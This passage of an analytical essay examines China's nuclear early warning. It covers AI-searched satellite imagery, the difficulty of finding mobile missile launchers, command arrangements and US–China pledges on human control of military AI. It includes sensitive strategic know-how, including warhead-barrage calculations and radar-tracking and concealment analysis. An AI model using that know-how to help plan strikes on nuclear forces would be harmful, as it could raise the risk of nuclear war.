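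This matters for nuclear warning because China would probably lose access to Western satellite pictures in a crisis with the United States and have to rely on its own satellites. In April the imaging company Planet Labs said Washington had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures of the Iran war zone indefinitely. China's military satellites may be sharper than the commercial ones Hu was discussing, but MizarVision's posts are not evidence of that.

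### Did Iran use the pictures?

An unnamed source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the ABC reporters that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using MizarVision's images to choose targets. A second unnamed US government source confirmed that this was the classified assessment. American officials and experts disagreed about how serious a threat such firms posed.

The House committee pointed to a strike on Prince Sultan air base on 27 March that destroyed an E-3 and damaged at least five tankers. MizarVision had labelled both types of aircraft there and continued to post pictures of the base during the war, so Iran could have used recent ones. But radar planes and tankers are obvious targets for any opponent, and Iran may have had its own pictures. The Financial Times reported that the Revolutionary Guard had acquired a Chinese-built satellite and that it photographed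 the base on 13, 14 and 15 March. L'Orient Today's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify this report.

When Washington imposed sanctions in May, the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that MizarVision "published open-source images", while another Chinese firm, The Earth Eye, provided imagery to Iran and Chang Guang collected imagery to support Iranian requests.

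In September, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution pictures from Chinese sources before and after a strike that killed three American soldiers in Jordan on 17 July. They did not name the firms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. Beijing denies that Chinese companies supply Iran with such pictures, and a White House official said no outside help had improved Iran's ability to strike. It is well documented that MizarVision published the pictures, but the claim that Iran used them to choose targets still depends on anonymous officials and the timing of the strikes.

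### What a nuclear attack would look like from above

The American build-up around Iran was visible because a long air campaign needs tankers, radar planes, air defences and supplies. A nuclear first strike could need much less preparation. The United States always has silo missiles ready to launch and some missile submarines at sea, so an order to fire them would change nothing that an imaging satellite could photograph.

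| Possible sign | Can imaging satellites see it? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers spread out to other airfields | Usually, once they have landed | An exercise, bad weather, or fear of an attack on their base |
| Missile submarines leave port | Often | A routine patrol, or a move to safety |
| Tankers and radar planes gather | Yes | A conventional operation |
| Submarines at sea move into firing positions | No, if they stay submerged | |
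| Silo crews receive launch orders | No | |

Even bombers are much easier to see on the ground than in the air. In 2025, Reuters found new Chinese bombers in satellite images of the South China Sea, but noted that pictures of them on patrol were rare, according to Fidelity's *Satellite images show fresh Chinese bomber deployment in South China Sea*.

China could use satellite counts of submarines in port to work out the largest submarine force that could attack it that day, though not where the submarines were. If satellites show eight of the 14 American missile submarines in port, no more than six can be at sea. Some of those six may be under a roof or in a dry dock, so the true number could be lower.

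Satellite images that show no attack preparations are therefore only partly reassuring. The Chinese argument that better reconnaissance can calm a crisis works well for a show of force but less well for a surprise strike, because a planner who wanted surprise would avoid preparations that satellites could see. The images would give better warning of a conventional war that might later turn nuclear, which is probably the more likely danger.

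### Exercises, decoys and precautions

When a government fears an attack, it moves its bombers and submarines to protect them. It might make the same moves before launching its own attack, so satellite images of the moves don't show whether it is protecting its forces or preparing to strike.

Suppose the United States would scatter its bombers in 95 of every 100 crises in which it meant to attack, and in 80 of every 100 in which it only feared an attack. If Chinese leaders had put the chance of an American attack at 1%, seeing the bombers scatter should raise it only to about 1.2%. In an ordinary week, when bombers rarely scatter, the same pictures would be strong evidence that something had changed, but they would still do little to show whether Washington feared an attack or was preparing one. If a country planning an attack were more likely than a fearful one to keep its bombers in place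 to preserve surprise, scattering should make an attack seem slightly less likely.

Exercises cause similar problems, and assuming that every build-up is an exercise would not solve them. In late 2021 and early 2022, Washington released commercial satellite pictures of Russian troops around Ukraine to persuade European leaders that Moscow was preparing to invade, while the Kremlin said it was holding exercises. The pictures showed that the troops were there, but deciding whether the Kremlin was lying required a judgement about its intentions.

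An opponent can also deliberately mislead observers. Painted outlines and inflatable models may fool a detector that relies only on shape, although radar or a second picture from another angle will expose some of them. Real aircraft make better decoys. Before American B-2 bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, the Pentagon sent a group of B-2s west over the Pacific to mislead people using flight-tracking software, while the strike force flew east. The B-2 can carry nuclear weapons, and the decoys were flying towards Asia. If China had been in a crisis with the United States that week, it could have mistaken a deception aimed at Iran for a threat to itself.

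Software can make these mistakes worse by combining several ambiguous signs into a confident warning. For example, a single order to hold an exercise might produce unusual counts at ten bases. If the system treats these counts as ten independent pieces of evidence, it will greatly overestimate the probability of an attack.

### Enough to raise the alert but not to launch

The case for acting on such a warning depends on what a mistake would cost:

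*act if the chance of attack is greater than: cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + benefit of acting rightly)*

If raising the alert in time would do 99 times as much good in a real attack as a needless alert would do harm, leaders should raise it once the chance of attack reaches 1%. The 1.2% in the bomber example would be enough. A mistaken nuclear launch, however, would start a nuclear war. Even on the generous assumption that launching before a real attack would do as much good as a mistaken launch would do harm, the chance of attack would have to exceed 50%. Pictures of bombers and ports could hardly justify that much confidence in an opponent's intentions. A launch at this stage would also be pre-emptive, which would clearly break China's no-first-use pledge.

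With hours or days of notice, China could instead recall crews from leave, scatter mobile launchers, and fit warheads only if the signs grew stronger. All of these steps are reversible, but the later ones carry a greater risk of accidents and look more threatening to American analysts watching by satellite.

A higher alert level can also affect how officers interpret a later launch report. If image software mistook an exercise for attack preparations, officers might believe that a single infrared alert had a 50% chance of being real, as in the earlier crisis example, when the chance was still 0.1%, as on an ordinary day. A cautious warning centre could use the images to decide how many people to put on duty, while leaving the launch detectors' settings and the standard of proof unchanged.

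### Is any of this connected to Chinese nuclear command?

No public source appears to show that China feeds AI analysis of satellite pictures into its nuclear command system. Saalman comes closest by including Jilin-1 in her survey of AI in nuclear and nuclear-related systems, where she associates it with simulation and modelling. That category is broad enough to include uncrewed boats, so Jilin-1's inclusion is weak evidence that its pictures reach nuclear commanders. She also quotes a 2024 study of Chinese nuclear command that describes over-the-horizon radars, other specialised radars and early-warning satellites supplying information to joint theatre command posts. The quoted passage does not mention imaging satellites.

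Other sources link the technology to conventional war. According to SpaceNews, the Pentagon's 2024 report described China using satellites and AI to track American and allied forces and improve precision strikes. The reported test of Wang's system involved a port, and MizarVision's best-known posts were about the Middle East.

A link is still plausible, because someone has to judge that China faces a nuclear threat before the Central Military Commission orders a higher nuclear alert. Satellite images of American bomber bases and submarine ports would be an obvious source for that judgment, and the military could pass them to the commission without building a dedicated nuclear warning system that outsiders might notice.

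## Can AI-searched imagery find China's mobile missiles?

Other countries, above all the United States, can use the same kind of image-searching software on China. As long as enough of China's mobile launchers can hide, Beijing can lose its silos in an attack and still retaliate. If an opponent could find and hit the launchers, it would no longer be safe for China to wait until after an attack to respond. This is the main way an opponent's AI could push China towards launch-on-warning.

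With today's satellites, the United States probably could not find enough scattered launchers to disarm China. Other problems may be harder than recognising a launcher in an image. The truck keeps moving while analysts study the image and a missile flies towards it, and fairly cheap measures can prevent satellites from imaging it at all. But Chinese leaders have to judge the American system from outside, and may fear that it works better than it does.

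### The argument that hiding no longer works

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case in *The New Era of Counterforce*, which they summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having a lot of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have undermined hardening. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

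Lieber and Press think better sensors are now making hiding less effective too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process and send the data much faster. Lieber and Press still call finding mobile forces "a major challenge". In their summary, they measure the change for silos but give only the direction of change for mobile missiles, so this half of their argument is less secure.

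Later versions of this argument give AI a larger role. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, writes that AI already helps sort raw intelligence and identify hidden and moving targets. He also stresses continuous observation, which shows how missile units normally operate. Software that had learned where a brigade usually shelters would have far fewer places to search. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) similarly argues that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, may expose mobile missiles and submarines.

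Other writers expect AI to matter more for engineering than for image analysis. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* says a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but that AI-assisted research could change that by the mid-2030s. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI would do this by cutting the cost of designing and producing large satellite constellations and missile defences. Pimpale expects AI to automate much software and design work in the mid-2030s. That date already looks late for software, though factories and rocket launches will be harder to speed up.

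Pimpale also notes that China keeps its launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker who struck without warning could aim at known locations without having to search. AI-searched imagery matters mainly once a crisis has led China to disperse its launchers.

### The launcher moves while the missile flies

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that is driving at 40 kilometres an hour. If no satellite sees it again, it could be anywhere inside a growing circle:

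*area = π × (speed × time)²*

After five minutes the circle covers about 35 square kilometres, and after 30 minutes about 1,260. Pimpale says radar satellites currently pass over a region about every 30 minutes, so the larger figure is closer to today's conditions.

The launcher can keep moving until the warhead lands. Even if the attacker fires on a picture only five minutes old, a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight arrives 20 minutes after the picture was taken, when the circle of possible launcher positions covers about 560 square kilometres. Sending the missile the launcher's new position in flight would solve this, but Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on outside signals, partly because an enemy could use the link to interfere with them.

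An attacker can also make up for a poor location with more warheads. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, worked out how many. Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took from an account of US war planning that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a missile truck within 2.875 kilometres. If roads are dense, the attacker has to cover the whole circle. If they are sparse, it has to cover only the roads, which Li put at 0.17 kilometres per square kilometre, the Chinese average at the time:

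*dense roads: warheads = area ÷ (2 × 2.875²)*

*average roads: warheads = (0.17 × area) ÷ (2 × 2.875)*

Applied to a truck at 40 kilometres an hour, Li's method gives these results:

| Age of the picture at impact | Area (square km) | Warheads, average roads | Warheads, dense roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 560 | 17 | 34 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 | 37 | 76 |
| 45 minutes | 2,830 | 84 | 171 |

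The last row would apply to an attacker whose image is 30 minutes old and whose weapon takes 15 minutes to arrive. To match the first row, the attacker would need weapons already close by, such as armed drones or stealth aircraft over China.

The real numbers could be lower, because roads bend and heavy trucks are slow in the hills. At 20 kilometres an hour, the area falls by three quarters. But China has built many roads since 2007, which pushes the estimate for average roads up towards the one for dense roads. Li estimated that a loaded DF-31 launcher weighs almost 56 tonnes, close to the limit for ordinary Chinese roads. He suspected that China had kept the missile small so that the truck could use those roads.

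Li assumed about 20 mobile missiles and concluded that several hundred American warheads could probably destroy them all if the United States knew where they were. China now has many more. Kristensen and colleagues count 150 or so launchers outside the new silo fields, of which roughly 130 are on trucks. Destroying those trucks at 17 warheads each would take about 2,200 warheads, roughly as many as the United States and Russia together keep on high alert, and the attacker would still have to destroy the silos. The total would fall if the trucks stayed close together, because the areas to be covered around them would overlap. Even so, China now has so many trucks that covering the roads with warheads is a poor substitute for knowing where the trucks are.

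### What software has found in satellite images

In the best-documented public experiment, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched for Chinese air-defence sites rather than mobile missiles. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* describes how they trained a neural network at the University of Missouri to find these sites across about 88,640 square kilometres of southeastern China. They had only 94 Chinese examples, but produced nearly 900,000 training images by shifting, rotating and flipping them and making black-and-white copies.

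The network took about 13 hours to process the area and returned 2,079 candidate locations. The area held only 16 known sites, so people still had to reject more than 99% of the candidates.

| | People alone | People with the network's list |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | Three analysts with some experience | Four novices |
| Average search time per person | About 60 hours | About 42 minutes |
| Accuracy (F1 score) | 90% | About 90% |

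The F1 score combines missed sites and false detections into a single figure. The network let people search about 80 times faster, but no more accurately.

At the same rate, about 150 people could review candidates from the whole of China every half hour. A large intelligence agency could manage that, and computers have become much faster since 2017. China's size is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to searching pictures once a satellite has taken them.

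But a launcher is much harder to find than an air-defence site. The sites were up to about 250 metres across, often with a distinctive ring of launch pads. Li puts a DF-31 launcher at 18 metres by 2.5, around a thousandth of the area of a large site. The sites also do not move, so the researchers could use an existing collection of archive pictures and leave out places where the pictures were too coarse. They could not reliably tell from one picture whether a site was active, because its launchers come and go, but someone hunting nuclear missiles would need to know whether the launchers were there.

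Two later papers are slightly more relevant. Cannaday and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, combined detections of a site's separate parts to find the whole site more reliably. The same approach might find garrisons and shelters. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an algorithm that is at least 95% accurate. The paper concentrates on passenger and cargo planes, and uses excavators and road graders as examples of small vehicles that are difficult to detect. Image software has improved greatly since then, but there appears to be no public test on nuclear missile launchers scattered across real Chinese roads.

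Even an excellent detector would mistake some ordinary lorries for launchers. If it made this mistake with one heavy lorry in a thousand, and the search area contained 100,000 of them, each search would produce 100 false detections, nearly as many as there are real launchers. Following each launcher from its garrison gate would avoid this problem, as long as the satellites never lost sight of it.

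### Following a truck by radar

Optical satellites can't see a mobile launcher at night or through thick cloud, so continuous tracking depends on radar. Ordinary radar images work best on stationary objects, but a radar satellite can follow traffic by detecting the slight change in frequency when its beam bounces off something moving towards or away from it. This method misses a truck that stops or drives across the beam.

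Li calculated how this would work against a constellation of 21 satellites that the United States was then planning and later cancelled. A launcher driving across the beam at 20 kilometres an hour would disappear for between 36 and 100 seconds and cover 200 to 560 metres. The radar could easily pick it up again on an empty desert road, but might be unable to distinguish it from other vehicles at a busy junction.

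Li estimated that a row of three-storey buildings beside the road would give the radar less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the truck, and that trees on both sides would hide it almost completely. A flat-sided metal cover would also reflect much of the beam away from the satellite. If the cover reduced the truck's radar signature to a fifth, the United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21, and a reduction to a fiftieth would raise the number to 200.

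AI could recover some of these losses, for example by comparing the size and speed of vehicles before and after a gap, but it could not identify which of ten sheds a truck had entered if no sensor recorded it going in.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald simulated the contest between mobile launchers and satellites in more detail and found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The cost estimate is probably the part of that finding that will go out of date soonest, since satellites and launches have been getting cheaper. Pimpale thinks a country could already build a constellation that continuously tracked trucks across an entire country, without any special advantage in AI, and says the United States plans to launch the first of a new set of satellites for tracking moving targets in 2028.

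### Tunnels, decoys and jamming

MacDonald nevertheless doubted that radar satellites would threaten mobile missiles, because China and Russia could counter the satellites with measures that are cheap or already available. Pimpale agrees about these measures but disagrees about the timing.

China could cover remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave oven door blocks microwaves. Optical satellites can see through mesh from directly above, so China would need opaque fabric as well. Decoy trucks would add false targets, and jammers could drown out the radar's echoes, though a jammer reveals its own position. Pimpale thinks a defender could do all of this within months. An attacker might respond with laser sensors that detect exhaust gas leaking from a covered road, and the defender might then use sealed tunnels or electric trucks.

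Pimpale argues that an attacker could exploit the months before the covers go up, especially if it had developed its satellites in secret. That seems unlikely to work with radar satellites, because they have to transmit and China could detect their pulses. Dozens of new satellites would also be hard to explain away, and China already has deep tunnels.

His better argument is that countermeasures could spoil the advantages of mobility. By Li's figures, one warhead covers about 5.75 kilometres of road. If China moved all its launchers onto 500 kilometres of covered road, an attacker could barrage it all with about 87 warheads, without finding any trucks. Covered roads therefore help only if there are many of them or if the trucks also have stronger shelters.

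China could also attack the satellites. Burdette (2025) argues in *Why the United States Should Not Fear a Space Pearl Harbor* that American space systems are more resilient than most people believe. If so, attacking them would be less dependable for China than hiding its missiles.

Neither mobile missiles nor the systems that hunt them are likely to hold a permanent advantage. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the two as evolving in response to each other. Showing that software can find today's launchers would be weak evidence that it could find launchers China had adapted to avoid it.

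### Why finding most of them is not enough

A disarming strike would have to destroy almost every launcher at about the same time. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that destroying a rival's whole arsenal would require pinpointing all its weapons, including submarines and mobile launchers. Press agrees that missing even a few could be catastrophic for the attacker.

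If an attacker had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 130 launchers, six or seven would survive on average. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that none survived would be about one in 800. A 90% chance of destroying them all would require a 99.9% chance against each one. A storm over one region could hide a whole brigade at once and ruin the attack. The attacker would also face the separate problem of Chinese submarines at sea.

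An attacker with a good missile defence can tolerate a less than perfect search. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors that each have a 55% chance of success. They could do very little against China's full force, but if seven missiles survived, each with one warhead and no decoys, the United States could fire four interceptors at each and would have roughly a three-in-four chance of stopping them all. Some of China's mobile missiles can probably carry several warheads, which would make interception much harder. Chinese planners still have reason to worry about search and missile defence together.

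### How much certainty does China need?

Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist on nuclear strategy, has questioned whether China needs a guaranteed ability to retaliate. His *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) modelled Soviet attacks on China's nuclear forces in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in each case. China did not have launch-on-warning during those years, which suggests that vulnerability alone does not force a country to adopt it.

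Wu explains this with what *Certainty of Uncertainty* calls "first strike uncertainty". China only had to keep an attacker from being sure of destroying all its missiles, even if China itself could not be sure that any would survive. According to a notice for *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu's seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, China has also put political control ahead of survivability.

On this view, American satellites that could find 80% of the launchers would change little, because no president could count on the other 20% being harmless. Much would depend on whether the United States came to believe it could find nearly all of them. Li saw a danger even if that belief was wrong, because American leaders who thought China's missiles no longer mattered might take more risks in a crisis.

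But Wu's model stops in 2010, and Press thinks China no longer tolerates a vulnerable force and is now building one that could certainly inflict massive retaliation. The 320 new silos are some evidence for that. After spending so much to reduce uncertainty, China might react more strongly to a threat to its launchers than it did in 2000. Press also says that even sceptics about AI accept that it will make the operators of nuclear forces less confident that their weapons would survive.

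### Do Chinese writers give this as a reason for early warning?

Chinese writers worry about American tracking of mobile launchers, but it is hard to find an official or military text that gives AI tracking as a reason for early warning or launch-on-warning.

In 2007, Li warned that American claims about tracking could do harm. If Chinese leaders believed they could hide their launchers, they could keep the warheads somewhere safer. But if American declarations convinced them that satellites could follow every launcher, they might have to consider putting warheads on mobile missiles, which would raise readiness and the risk of an accident. Li did not suggest launching before impact, which was hardly an option because he assumed that China would have no effective early-warning system for another ten or fifteen years. In their 2018 report, Chen and Zhu likewise linked tracking to pressure to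 strike first rather than to early warning.

Missile defence is a more common complaint. In the abstract of *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls the American programme a potentially destabilising factor between China and the United States, and the Chinese government also complains about it in its 2025 white paper. The notice for Wu's seminar mentions missile defence alongside American advances in counterforce, which could include better sensors as well as more accurate weapons.

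Precise conventional weapons are another long-standing concern. The 2002 US Nuclear Posture Review, which Li cites, proposed combining long-range precision weapons with real-time intelligence to attack mobile missiles. This would need far better tracking than a nuclear attack, because a conventional warhead has a much smaller lethal radius. Launching nuclear weapons on warning of a conventional attack would also be especially hard to reconcile with China's no-first-use pledge.

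Western scholars link the issue to launch-on-warning more directly. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that threats to China's ability to retaliate could put strong pressure on it to enlarge its force or adopt a posture such as launch-on-warning, which they classed as first use. China has since greatly enlarged its force. That may have eased the pressure to launch early, but much of the growth was in silos, which make early launch more tempting.

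Chinese writers may also have concerns they don't publish, since explaining which sensors could find the launchers would help an opponent. Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, observed that Chinese scholars generally concentrate on whether China's weapons would survive, while most Western scholars worry about escalation. Fear of AI-searched imagery would fit that older Chinese concern about survival, and Beijing could act on that fear without mentioning AI.

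## Who would order a launch, and what "human control" covers

Only a few people in China could order a launch in response to a warning. Formally, they are the members of the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top political body. In practice, the decision probably belongs to Xi Jinping, who leads both and has removed most of the commission's other members. His 2024 agreement with President Biden on human control of that decision does not cover software that China might use to detect an attack.

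### From the warning centre to the missile crew

Until April 2024 the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, ran China's large warning radars. Xi then replaced it with three smaller forces that report directly to the Central Military Commission. Cheng thinks this has probably brought early warning under the commission's closer supervision, but she does not say which force now runs it. The best guess is the Aerospace Force, because it inherited the old force's space units.

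If that is right, the officers who report an attack do not belong to the force that would respond to it. This is a modest safeguard, since a missile brigade cannot act on its own reading of a satellite signal. A warning must also pass from one organisation to another before anyone can respond.

The commission has commanded the nuclear missiles directly since 1967, when it issued regulations that put their deployment, movement and use under its control. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, contrasts this with the other services, which take operational orders through regional headquarters now called theatre commands. A launch order would probably pass through Rocket Force headquarters and a missile base, but the missile force's automated command system lets headquarters send an order straight to a brigade, battalion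 or company.

Saalman quotes a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute in which the expected route is even shorter, going directly from the commission to the launch units. The two accounts differ on which headquarters an urgent order would skip, but neither includes a role for the theatre commands. Theatre command posts reportedly receive early-warning data, so a theatre commander might see signs of a nuclear attack but have no say in the nuclear response.

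Skipping levels of command would save time in a launch on warning, but fewer people could question the order. Commanders in Beijing could at least follow events, because the system carries live video and sound of launch preparations. If an attack cut every link, officers could carry orders to the missile units by hand. That would work for delayed retaliation but be far too slow for a launch before impact.

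China probably also has technical locks that stop a crew from using a warhead without authorisation. Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with them in the 1990s but did not get it, so China either developed its own or got help from Russia. Locks should make launch-on-warning easier to accept for leaders who want tight control, because crews could keep armed missiles without being able to fire them on their own. But Cunningham points out that China went on storing warheads separately from missiles even after it probably had locks, although this made the force more vulnerable. Its leaders apparently did not think locks alone were enough.

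### Three, four or six stages of alert

Sources differ on how many stages China's nuclear alert system has, mostly because they count different things. Kristensen and colleagues list six stages, while Cunningham describes three. The last column of this table gives the closest match between the two.

| Stage | What happens | Cunningham's level |
|---|---|---|
| Standing alert | Day-to-day readiness | First: warheads and missiles are apart |
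| Class 3 preparations | Missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security | Second: units prepare to carry out launch orders |
| Class 2 preparations | Bases, with their air defences and ground crews, go to maximum readiness | Second |
| Class 1 preparations | Designated base commanders may launch once a formal order arrives | Third: units are ready to carry out launch orders |
| Preparatory order | Mobile units enter their launch sites and silo crews begin pre-launch work, to a precise timetable | Not counted |
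| Formal order | The Central Military Commission authorises the launch | Not counted |

The first four are conditions that a unit can stay in for days or weeks, and the last two are orders, so there are four stages or six depending on whether the orders are counted. Cunningham's three levels seem to merge Class 3 and Class 2, though the boundaries may not match exactly.

Class 1 settles in advance who will act on a formal launch order. The base commander still needs that order, so Class 1 is not advance permission to launch.

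To launch on warning, China would have to complete the last two stages within the minutes of warning its sensors provide. The preparatory order's precise timetable suits a leadership that has absorbed an attack and is choosing when to reply, but a launch on warning has to happen as soon as possible. Beijing could merge the two orders, though this would remove a pause in which someone might notice a mistake. It could also issue the preparatory order during a crisis, before any missile had been fired, which would leave crews waiting, perhaps for days, for a single message to launch.

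The staffing of backup headquarters is another obstacle to launching on warning in peacetime. According to Cunningham, the missile force staffs its reserve and rear command posts only at the second and third alert levels. If an attack destroyed the main headquarters on an ordinary day, there might be nobody on duty at the others. Cunningham described these arrangements in 2019, before China built its new silo fields, and they may have changed. If they haven't, the arrangements suggest that China still expects some notice before a nuclear war.

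### A decision made for a committee

Cunningham writes that the top leaders on the Central Military Commission and the Standing Committee must authorise both a higher alert and the use of nuclear weapons. Each body has had seven members in recent years, and Xi belongs to both, so together they have had 13 members. If a submarine attack left four minutes for the decision, each of them would have less than 20 seconds to speak. Even the 19 minutes that China might have after a launch from the United States would give each person only about a minute and a half.

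The leaders could get around this by meeting early in a crisis and agreeing on what Xi should do if a warning came. The decision would still formally be collective, but they would be making it without knowing how many missiles the sensors would report or how sure the warning officers would be.

Xi's purges have reduced the problem, but in an unhealthy way, by removing senior military leaders. In July 2023 he removed the Rocket Force's commander, its political commissar and several other senior officers, and filled the top two posts with men from the navy and the air force. The defence minister lost his post that October. On 28 August 2026, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli lost their seats on the Central Military Commission. Zhang had been a vice chairman, and Liu had run the commission's Joint Staff Department, which handles military operations. Their removal left the commission with only two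 active members, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party expelled both men in September, according to China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

Below that level, acting or unconfirmed officers appear to hold many senior posts, according to observers cited in CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

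A commission of two can decide faster than a commission of seven, but it has fewer people who could tell Xi that a warning looked wrong. Tong Zhao, whom Cheng cites, describes an increasingly closed circle around Xi, chosen for loyalty, with less discussion of nuclear policy. Lower in the chain of command, an acting commander who wants to keep the job has reason to fear both missing a real attack and raising a false alarm. Outsiders can't tell which fear is stronger, and it probably varies by officer.

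### Why Xi is unlikely to delegate

A leader who worries about being killed before giving the order can authorise commanders in advance to launch under certain conditions. Cheng doubts that Xi would do this, because Xi has centralised power and seems unsure how reliable the military is. The purges strengthen this argument, since a leader who keeps dismissing his missile commanders is unlikely to trust them with an irreversible decision. Cunningham found no evidence that earlier Chinese leaders had authorised launches in advance.

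If China's leaders refuse to delegate launch authority, though, an attack that hits Beijing first might leave nobody with the authority to retaliate. A leader can accept that risk and wait out an attack, delegate authority, or plan to launch on warning, before the warheads land. For a leader who refuses to share authority and fears a strike on the capital, central control is therefore a reason to launch early. Analysts usually treat the party's insistence on central control as an obstacle to launch-on-warning, and central control of warheads in peacetime probably is one.

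An officer cannot carry an order by hand to the crew of a submerged submarine, and Cunningham thinks this difficulty may lead Chinese leaders to consider delegating authority at sea. There is no public sign that they have.

There is at least one sign that superiors in the missile force reward speed. Richter and Tom identify the officer who won praise for removing slow security steps as the director of the Second Office of the Rocket Force Equipment Research Academy. They cite a US National Defense University publication of 21 November 2025, which is probably the summary of Logan and Saunders's study, since the publisher and date match. The story is therefore second-hand, and it lacks the most important detail, which is what the officer removed. Dropping a second person's approval could remove the main protection against an unauthorised launch, while dropping a duplicate password check would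 do little harm.

This is compatible with a leadership obsessed with control if the steps only slowed orders coming down from Beijing. A government can speed up its own orders and still make it impossible for a crew to fire without one. That would protect it well against a rogue officer but give it no extra protection against a mistaken order from the top.

### What the leaders have promised

Governments have made several statements about human control of military AI, which differ in what humans are supposed to control. The first four rows here come from Saalman's account of the official wording up to 2025.

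| Date | Statement | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Chinese position paper at the United Nations | "Relevant weapon systems" |
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Xi and President Biden | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | "All relevant weapons systems" |
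| November 2026 | Washington's account of the Trump–Xi talks | Any military decision made by AI |
| November 2026 | Beijing's account of the same talks | AI in general |

The statement by Xi and Biden was an advance because it named nuclear weapons, which China's earlier papers had not done. It followed talks on AI between the two governments that May. But it was very short, and Saalman notes that China has not made clear what it means by "human control".

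A year later, the white paper returned to the older and broader phrase. Saalman reads this as a sign that China's position is open to change. That may be so, but a document covering every kind of weapon would naturally use general language, and the phrase does not contradict what Xi agreed with Biden. Its weakness is the word "relevant", which lets Beijing decide which systems count. It is also unclear whether a warning centre is a weapon system.

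China has also declined to endorse the *Blueprint for Action*, a 2024 declaration on military AI that 63 countries supported. The declaration stresses human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China accepted almost the same principle in its statement with the United States two months later. China may therefore have objected to the forum, which Saalman describes as Western-driven, or to other parts of the text.

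Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", meaning super intelligence (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower agreement, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and adds that neither side has explained how this would work. Trump said only that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails".

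Beijing gave yet another version, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The agreement Bessent described appears in no written statement released after the talks, according to the Voice of America report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

If Bessent's account is accurate, the new agreement covers more decisions than the 2024 one but requires less human control over them. A person who approves whatever the software recommends is "involved" in the decision but may not control it. The 2024 statement is still the firmest commitment the two countries share on nuclear weapons, because both governments endorsed the same wording.

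### What software can settle before a human decides

Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to build a system that retaliates automatically, which would be the most alarming use of AI. But a country can keep people in the decision process and still use AI for anything from processing early-warning data to choosing targets, according to the Jamestown Foundation article on AI in nuclear weapons.

Suppose that four minutes after a reported launch, Xi receives a message stating with 97% confidence that several missiles are on their way from North Dakota, and listing three possible responses. If he chooses one, he has kept his promise to Biden, since a human has decided to use nuclear weapons.

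By then, however, software may have settled a good deal:

- It discarded thousands of other signals as harmless, so nobody saw them.
- It classified the remaining tracks as missiles instead of, say, reflections.
- It merged the sensor readings into one score, which hid the fact that radar had not yet detected anything.
- It put the responses in order, with the quickest first.

Xi could refuse to act, but to have a good reason he would need information missing from the message, or an adviser who had looked at the separate readings and was willing to disagree with what the screen showed.

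The American wording of 2022 comes closer to covering this because it includes actions critical to "informing" the decision, so it should apply to a warning centre as well as to the president. But it only requires a human "in the loop", and an officer who forwards a combined score without checking it arguably meets that standard. It is also unclear how long the United States will keep this wording. Saalman notes that the Trump administration did not publish its own nuclear posture review in 2025, and she thinks American policy may be changing.

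### Do people overrule a confident machine?

How much this gap matters depends on how readily people accept clear answers from software. Psychologists call the tendency to accept them too readily automation bias.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

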